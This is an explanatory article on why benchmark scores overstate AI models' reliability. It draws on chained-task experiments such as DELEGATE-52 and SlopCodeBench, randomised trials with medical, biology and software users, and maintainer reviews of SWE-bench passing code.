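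But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall over time even when it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in the original paper. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The combined success rate drops quickly at first, as the hard tasks fail, and then slowly, because most of the tasks that haven't yet failed are easy.

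Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to try to separate these explanations. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a similar two-hour task once. If the risk falls as the task goes on, the agent is more likely to complete the two-hour task. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model, and for five leading models in METR's older data the evidence pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, the results for leading models depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These data also can't rule out that long tasks are harder per minute. The half-life model is therefore still a reasonable first guess, but a poor basis for predicting how often an agent will reach 99% reliability.

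### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested long chains directly, with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each message then named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time. But by the fifteenth message, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until the sixty-ninth message. Its accuracy per step must therefore have fallen, whereas the simple formula assumes it stays constant.

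To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect after 100 messages, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, which the researchers call self-conditioning. This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong.

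Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first error. It matters when a partly correct result is still useful, or when someone could have fixed the first error if more errors hadn't followed.

In a further test, models received many words in one message and could reason before giving the total. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, these limits correspond to 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per step. On a benchmark of separate additions, the two models would have scored less than 0.2 percentage points apart, even though their limits differed by a factor of 18. Both models are now old, and a spreadsheet could do this task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

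### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, who also worked on the split-conversation experiments, later introduced the DELEGATE-52 benchmark with Schnabel and Neville in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). It has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The model receives a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens with an instruction to change it, then an instruction to change it back. In one case, the model splits the accounts of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key for each edit.

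In the main experiment, 19 models each worked through ten such pairs in sequence, or 20 edits. Only the documents carried over from one edit to the next, not the earlier instructions or the model's replies, so a long conversation history can't explain the losses.

Each field has its own program, which splits the original and final versions into parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

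A model that left the document unchanged would get a perfect score, since the document would still match the original. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 check whether the models had made 12,409 of the edits. It classified 93.8% as carried out at least in part, and 16.7% as carried out only in part. A partial edit is probably easier to undo than a complete one, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

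### Does the formula predict the damage?

The scores measure how much of a document survives, not the chance of success, but the same formula applies if each pair of edits preserves the same share of what remains. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% after one pair. At that rate, it would have preserved 0.943¹⁰, or 55.6%, after ten pairs, but it preserved 71.5%.

| Model | After one pair | After ten pairs, if loss were constant | After ten pairs, observed |
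|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% |

All six models did better than predicted because their losses slowed. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in its first pair of edits, but only 0.8% of what remained in the tenth pair. Some documents were probably easy to preserve throughout, while fragile ones lost most of their content early.

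Repeating edits also reduced losses. Most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so later pairs were often repeats. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved about 87% of the content when it repeated one pair ten times, compared with about 67% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues expect that losses would have been larger if every edit had been new.

When two models scored similarly after one pair of edits, those scores were a poor predictor of how the models would compare later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one pair and almost 16 points apart after ten. But the ranking of all 19 models changed little between one pair and ten, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5 Nano last both times.

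The averages also make the losses look more gradual than they were. Most of the loss came from single pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points. These drops accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Counting them also tests the formula more directly, because a run either has had such a drop or it hasn't. GPT-5.4 had one during the first pair in 13.9% of runs. At that rate, 22% of runs would have completed all ten pairs without one (0.861¹⁰), but about 45% did. Uneven difficulty and repeated edits would both produce this pattern.

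The best models' errors may also be harder to notice. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the losses for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models more often kept an entry but introduced an error into it. Someone checking the Hack Club accounts might notice that a page was missing, but could easily miss one altered payment.

### Fields, file sizes and tools

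Python code was the exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it with essentially no loss, whereas even Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.2 generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, and better on local changes than on edits that reorganised the whole document. Wang and colleagues found that many agent tests involve programming. Because repeated edits damage Python code the least, scores on programming tests are a poor guide to how well a model will preserve a recipe or a set of accounts.

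Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions. The table gives GPT-5.4's results.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens, five fields | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens, same five fields | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The main experiment included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model didn't need. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after twenty, so a test with one pair of edits would have missed most of the harm they caused.

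The gap between short and long documents also widened, from 7 points to more than 31. Laban and colleagues describe the effects of document size and number of edits as multiplying each other, but a constant rate of loss would have widened the gap even more, leaving short documents at 76% and long ones at 35%. The widening therefore doesn't show that long documents become especially fragile late in a job.

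All four GPT models tested with tools did worse with them, by an average of 6 points after twenty edits. The models could read and write files and run code, so they should have been able to change one line without retyping the rest. But they had to process two to five times as much input, and the edits needed judgement, so a short program couldn't make them. The harness was also basic, so this result doesn't show that a well-designed one would fail.

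With 100 edits instead of 20, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%. This is a serious loss for anyone who needs the document, but a constant rate of loss would have left only 5%. Most of the later edits were repeats, which probably helped keep the score up. Scores for all four models in this experiment were still falling at the end, though more slowly.

Laban and colleagues also tested nine image-editing models on photographs, and the best scored only about 30% after 20 edits. These scores are less convincing because they depend on how closely the result matches the original picture. If a model turns green leaves to autumn colours and back again, a person would accept many shades of green that would lower the score.

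*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks for agents, also found that performance falls substantially when the steps depend more on one another. But it compares different tasks, whereas DELEGATE-52 follows the same documents through a series of edits.

### Progress and Microsoft's caveats

After 20 edits, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. The two versions were 16 months apart. Chaining also made recent improvements easier to see. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the score after one pair of edits rose by 3.5 points, from 90.8% to 94.3%, while the score after ten pairs (20 edits) rose by 11 points, from 60.5% to 71.5%. Sinha and colleagues had predicted this effect.

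Laban, Schnabel and Neville all work for Microsoft, which later published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The statement describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It puts strong models' losses at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% on average for Python. It also points out that the study didn't measure whether models completed their tasks or users were satisfied, and that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools.

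These are fair limits on what the study can show. A person who opened the file after each edit would catch some of the large failures. But Microsoft sells such systems, and its statement gives no figures for how much they reduce the losses. The experiment was also easier for the models because every instruction was complete. Laban and colleagues expect vague requests and changes of mind to increase the damage.

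### Programs that agents extend

Python files survived repeated edits well, but software developers rarely change a program only to change it back. They add features, and each new feature has to work with the existing code.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks built from the release histories of seven Python projects. Each task requires about as many changes as a new release, spread over 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of those in SWE-bench Verified, where each task is usually a single reported problem. By the simple formula, we would expect a drop of that size if the agent had to solve four or five separate problems in a row. But the problems in the two benchmarks may not be equally hard. The agent also starts from code written by the project's own developers, so it doesn't have to build on its own earlier mistakes.

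*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead makes agents build on their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second stage adds two programming languages, the third a more complex kind of search, the fourth automatic corrections and the fifth three more languages. An agent that designs everything around Python at the start will have to rewrite a lot of its program later.

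Under strict marking, a stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, solved 14.8% of stages, and no model completed a whole problem. Its score rises to 28.1% without the tests from earlier stages, and to 66.8% with only the core tests, which cover functions that the specification states or shows. The strict score is therefore low largely because of hidden tests of details and error handling, though mistakes carried forward also lower it.

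Averaged over the models, agents passed the core tests in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of last stages. The agents' earlier design choices may have caused this drop, but the later stages may also have been harder. Starting some agents at a late stage with well-written code would have helped separate the two explanations.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. A main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The same measure of concentration rose in 53% of 473 human-written projects, and much more slowly. However, this compares a whole new feature from an agent with a single saved change from a person, which may be only a few lines long.

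Messy code may not have caused most of the failures, at least over three to eight stages. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, the share of its code's complexity found in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the model's strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. They also mention EvoClaw, a similar benchmark that chains agents' code across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

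Newer models score barely higher than older ones on SlopCodeBench. Snorkel AI, a company that supported the research, lists strict scores of 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 14.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is three stages out of 196, which could easily be chance. Under the simple formula, however, small gains on each step should produce large gains over a chain. Some hidden tests may check details that no agent could infer from the specification, which would limit every model's strict score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Astra scored only 69.4% on the core tests, less than three points above GPT-5.5.

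## Trials with human users

In most of the experiments so far, a program or another model supplied the requests. Real users choose what to mention, interpret the reply and decide whether to act on it, and a mistake at any of these steps can keep the model's knowledge from helping them. A real user in Jay's position might forget to mention the melting, or see "5 hours" and dismiss the answer as silly.

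A randomised trial measures the result of this whole process. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, or randomly choose which tasks a person may use it for. The two groups should then be otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model.

A model that answers every benchmark question correctly may not help people who would have found the same answers with a search engine. A trial's result therefore depends on the resources the comparison group could use, as well as on the model.

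### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which information mattered.

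Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and in a further experiment they used GPT-4o to simulate the patient.

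| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Person without a model | about 47% | no significant difference from people with a model |

People with a chatbot did worse than people without one at naming relevant conditions, and about the same at choosing care. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If people with a chatbot named one a third of the time, the control group did so an estimated 47% of the time.

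The drop from 95% to 34.5%, which has attracted the most attention, may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when they worked alone, part of their advantage came from the marking. Answer length couldn't affect the score for level of care, because everyone chose a single level. The average gap on that score was at least 12 points, though it wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3. Working alone, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so they would often have given bad advice even to people who described everything perfectly.

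### Where the right answers got lost

The conversations show roughly where the accuracy was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, with an average of 69%. So about 26 of the original 95 points were lost because the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between its suggestion and the participant's final answer. At most about half of the good suggestions can have made it into the final answers.

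Incomplete questions probably explain much of the first loss. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added symptoms later. If a user never mentions a decisive symptom, the 1/k limit on guessing applies here too. Doctors avoid this limit by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the problem the "preformulation gap", because somebody has already turned a benchmark case into a usable description, whereas a patient's first message may not be usable.

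Models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The figures suggest that the second loss came more from people being unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones than from distrust. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. Some people also trusted the chatbot for poor reasons, such as its apparent confidence.

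Users can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions on skin problems with help from a model. They weren't told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on bad answers. This result is more favourable than the British one, though doctors are much better placed than the public to judge a medical answer.

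All three models in the British trial are old, and none reasoned at length before answering. Given the full scenario, they still named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions. To close the gap there, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its best suggestion easier to recognise. Advice on the level of care had much more room to improve.

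The trial can't fully separate these causes, because Bean and colleagues didn't vary them one at a time. They could have given some participants a complete description to paste in, which would have removed the incomplete questions but not the difficulty of judging the reply. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness from a written description. People with real chest pain can say how it feels and have more reason to take care, although they may also be frightened. Low effort can't easily explain why participants with chatbots did worse than the control group, who got the same pay, but it may explain some of the gap between their results and those of the model alone.

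### Benchmarks and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

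Simulated patients were a poor substitute for human users too. They chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone, so the simulation did not reproduce the drop in accuracy seen with people on this task. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's success on the same scenarios, although the estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

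The experiments that split a request over several messages did not establish whether real people would do better or worse than simulated ones. In this trial, real people did worse, but a simulator built to hold back facts may behave differently from one that plays a patient. The result therefore doesn't establish whether real people would also do worse in coding or maths.

The trial also provides a little evidence about rankings. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming relevant conditions on its own, but it mentioned one in the most conversations with users. That lead was within the margin of error, and its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

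### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied manual work, whereas a medical chatbot's user only has to make a decision. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over the summer of 2025. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

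The five tasks represented parts of a virology workflow. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Of the 77 people given access to language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without access. Many people had expected more because of benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents'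 estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts.

The result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because hardly anyone succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Other measures favoured the models. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate was 1.4 times as high with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the low completion rates had become apparent, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but the trial as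 a whole fits a modest benefit better than no benefit.

Novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, which could help explain why the effect wasn't larger. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Yet people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so a lack of use doesn't explain much of the result on that task. The models also made frequent errors on one of the other tasks. Practical skill, which is often learned fastest by watching someone, seems to have mattered too, since both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

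We can't tell from the trial how much each of these contributed. A third group given correct written instructions would have helped. If that group had failed as often as the others, poor answers from the models could hardly have been the main obstacle.

A computer-based study gives some idea of how much difference physical work makes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This is about a 3.4-fold rise in accuracy, while the reported 4.16-fold improvement is in the odds of a right answer. Novices with models often matched or beat both the models alone and human experts. Untrained users can therefore get substantial help from a model when they need only an answer, so bad prompting is less likely to have been the whole problem in the laboratory. But the people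 and the tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Developers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI in software work. It was run by METR, which also produced the task-length data in the last section. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. The developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

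The outcome was the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

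Developers could choose when to use the AI. An optional tool shouldn't slow down someone who always knows when it will help, so they must have misjudged this fairly often or accepted slower work because it was easier. Both explanations are close to the opposite of distrust. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

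The developers' requests were often incomplete, which was hard to avoid because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the developers knew unwritten things about them that the AI didn't. Lack of practice seems a less likely cause of the slowdown, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount. The comparison was also unusually demanding, since the developers could do the work quickly without help. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed, but they had too few tasks to measure any of them separately. They warn against applying the result to newer models, or to developers working on unfamiliar code.

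The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new trial ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, which one compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

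Some developers therefore declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure 10%. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people even pickier. Some participants also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

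The new estimate for ten developers from the original trial was an 18% reduction in time, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, it was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR (2026) thinks the real savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Company records cover far more people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so it is hard to know how the same teams would have done without it. Project maintainers can judge the quality of the finished code more directly by reviewing it.

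### Why trials lag behind models

The medical trial was published about 16 months after its last participant had finished, when its models were well out of date. The biology trial fell behind while it was still running. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, counted four launches of leading models in those eight weeks. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a note for METR (2026), Righetti writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Some biology benchmarks cost a similar amount, but researchers can rerun a benchmark on next month's model, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

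Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. The plan seems sensible, at least for products that a company can withdraw or restrict if the results are bad. But it also depends on the relationship between scores and outcomes staying fairly stable between trials, and the medical results give little reason to assume that it will.

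Righetti points out that an old trial can also understate what the same model will eventually do for people, because users get better at using it and other companies build better tools around it. By 2026, the developers in METR's trials had become so attached to AI that the obvious comparison group, developers working without it, was disappearing.

Researchers can avoid that problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model was therefore much more useful to people, at least for this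 job. But the job had a clear goal and an automatic measure of success, much like a benchmark item. Comparing two models also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

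## Expert review of completed work and paid jobs

An automatic grader checks only what someone specified in advance, so a page of unreadable working on Jay's snowball problem earns full marks if the final answer is 5. At work, a colleague may have to read the result, fit it into existing work and maintain it for years, so readability, documentation and the team's unwritten rules matter too. A program can't easily judge these things, so some researchers ask experts instead.

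### What a SWE-bench test checks

SWE-bench takes its items from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone reported that Django's function for checking a visitor's username and password searched the database even when it had received no username. Django's developers fixed this with two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

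OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

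These tests give the same mark to a neat two-line fix and a convoluted hundred-line one that duplicates code elsewhere in the project. They don't check whether the model documented its change, followed the project's style or wrote its own tests.

### Passing code that maintainers reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of marking on 18 tasks from two projects in its trial of experienced developers. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters. A family emoji is several characters joined together, so an ordinary cut can split it. The human author's 26 tests check, for example, that the function returns the pizza when asked for the second emoji in a row of three. None of them checks whether the explanation of the function makes sense.

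An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes in detail and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the human author's tests had missed.

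The passing changes still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish one, whereas the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task across all the tasks. The 52-minute difference may overstate the time each change would have saved, because the tasks the agent passed may have been quicker than average. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own developers, both projects have unusually strict standards, and the harness was basic.

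A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR also gave the four reviewers 47 of the original human changes and didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of these rejections were probably over small matters of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68:

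adjusted rate = share of issues with an acceptable change / 0.68

The study's published counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of issues on average, and that the maintainers would have accepted changes for about 21%, or 31% after the adjustment. The maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the models' changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written changes. Even after the adjustment, nearly half of the models' passing changes would have failed review. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from models as often as good code from humans.

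The human changes had an advantage because most developers revise their work after reviewers comment on it, while the models had a single attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, a fault in every passing change in the smaller study. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from poor style to breaking other parts of the project or failing to solve the problem. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems, so the results don't show a fixed limit on what the models could do.

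The maintainers' reviews show that a test score can greatly exaggerate how much of a model's code a project could use. METR expressed this gap in terms of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that led the field at their release.

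### Tests that reject good work

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because faulty tests were failing correct code. OpenAI had selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers. In a later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138.

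In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that weren't in the description. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. These prompts are underspecified and the model can't ask for clarification, and the 1/k limit on guessing is very low when k is the number of names a programmer might choose.

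The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5%, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). On the full 500 problems, that would mean passing roughly 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. A very good programmer might guess some of the unstated details, but memorization more likely explains many of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of official fixes, and Gemini could do so from a problem's identification code alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that looked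 almost impossible. In one, it recalled the name of a setting that the tests required but the description omitted.

Some models therefore lost marks for correct work and gained marks for having seen the answers, and we can't tell from the score alone how far these effects cancelled out. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer signs of memorisation. Fable 5 scored 80.3% there, but the problems are different, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference in scores.

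Testing on private code removes most of the concern that models memorized the solutions in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks from companies' unpublished code, such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is far below 95.5%.

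METR found much less evidence of unfair tests. In a small check of code that had failed, the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. This result differs from OpenAI's audit partly because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, whether or not a model had written one. Faulty tests affect scores most for models that can solve nearly all the other problems.

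### Weak harnesses and tight limits

A poor harness can also lower a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. METR's maintainers reviewed code from before that upgrade, when Epoch's scores tended to be lower than those the models' developers reported. METR guesses that the older harness affected test scores and acceptance rates about equally, but nobody has repeated the review with the new one.

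On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI gives the higher figure in its announcement. A shared harness is better for comparing models, but it can badly understate what a model can do with software designed for that model.

Tight output limits cause a similar problem, because a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers. When Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, it set the limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Such a limit would cut a model's score from 80% to about 62%, if the lost runs were no harder than the rest.

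### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Some newer tests have people judge the finished work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as human workers on 74.9% of the tasks. That model is now several releases old.

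Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to select GDPval's fields by their share of GDP, because AI matters much more in some fields than in others. Their rival benchmark leaves out areas such as government and real estate. This objection to GDPval's choice of work doesn't imply that its scores are too high.

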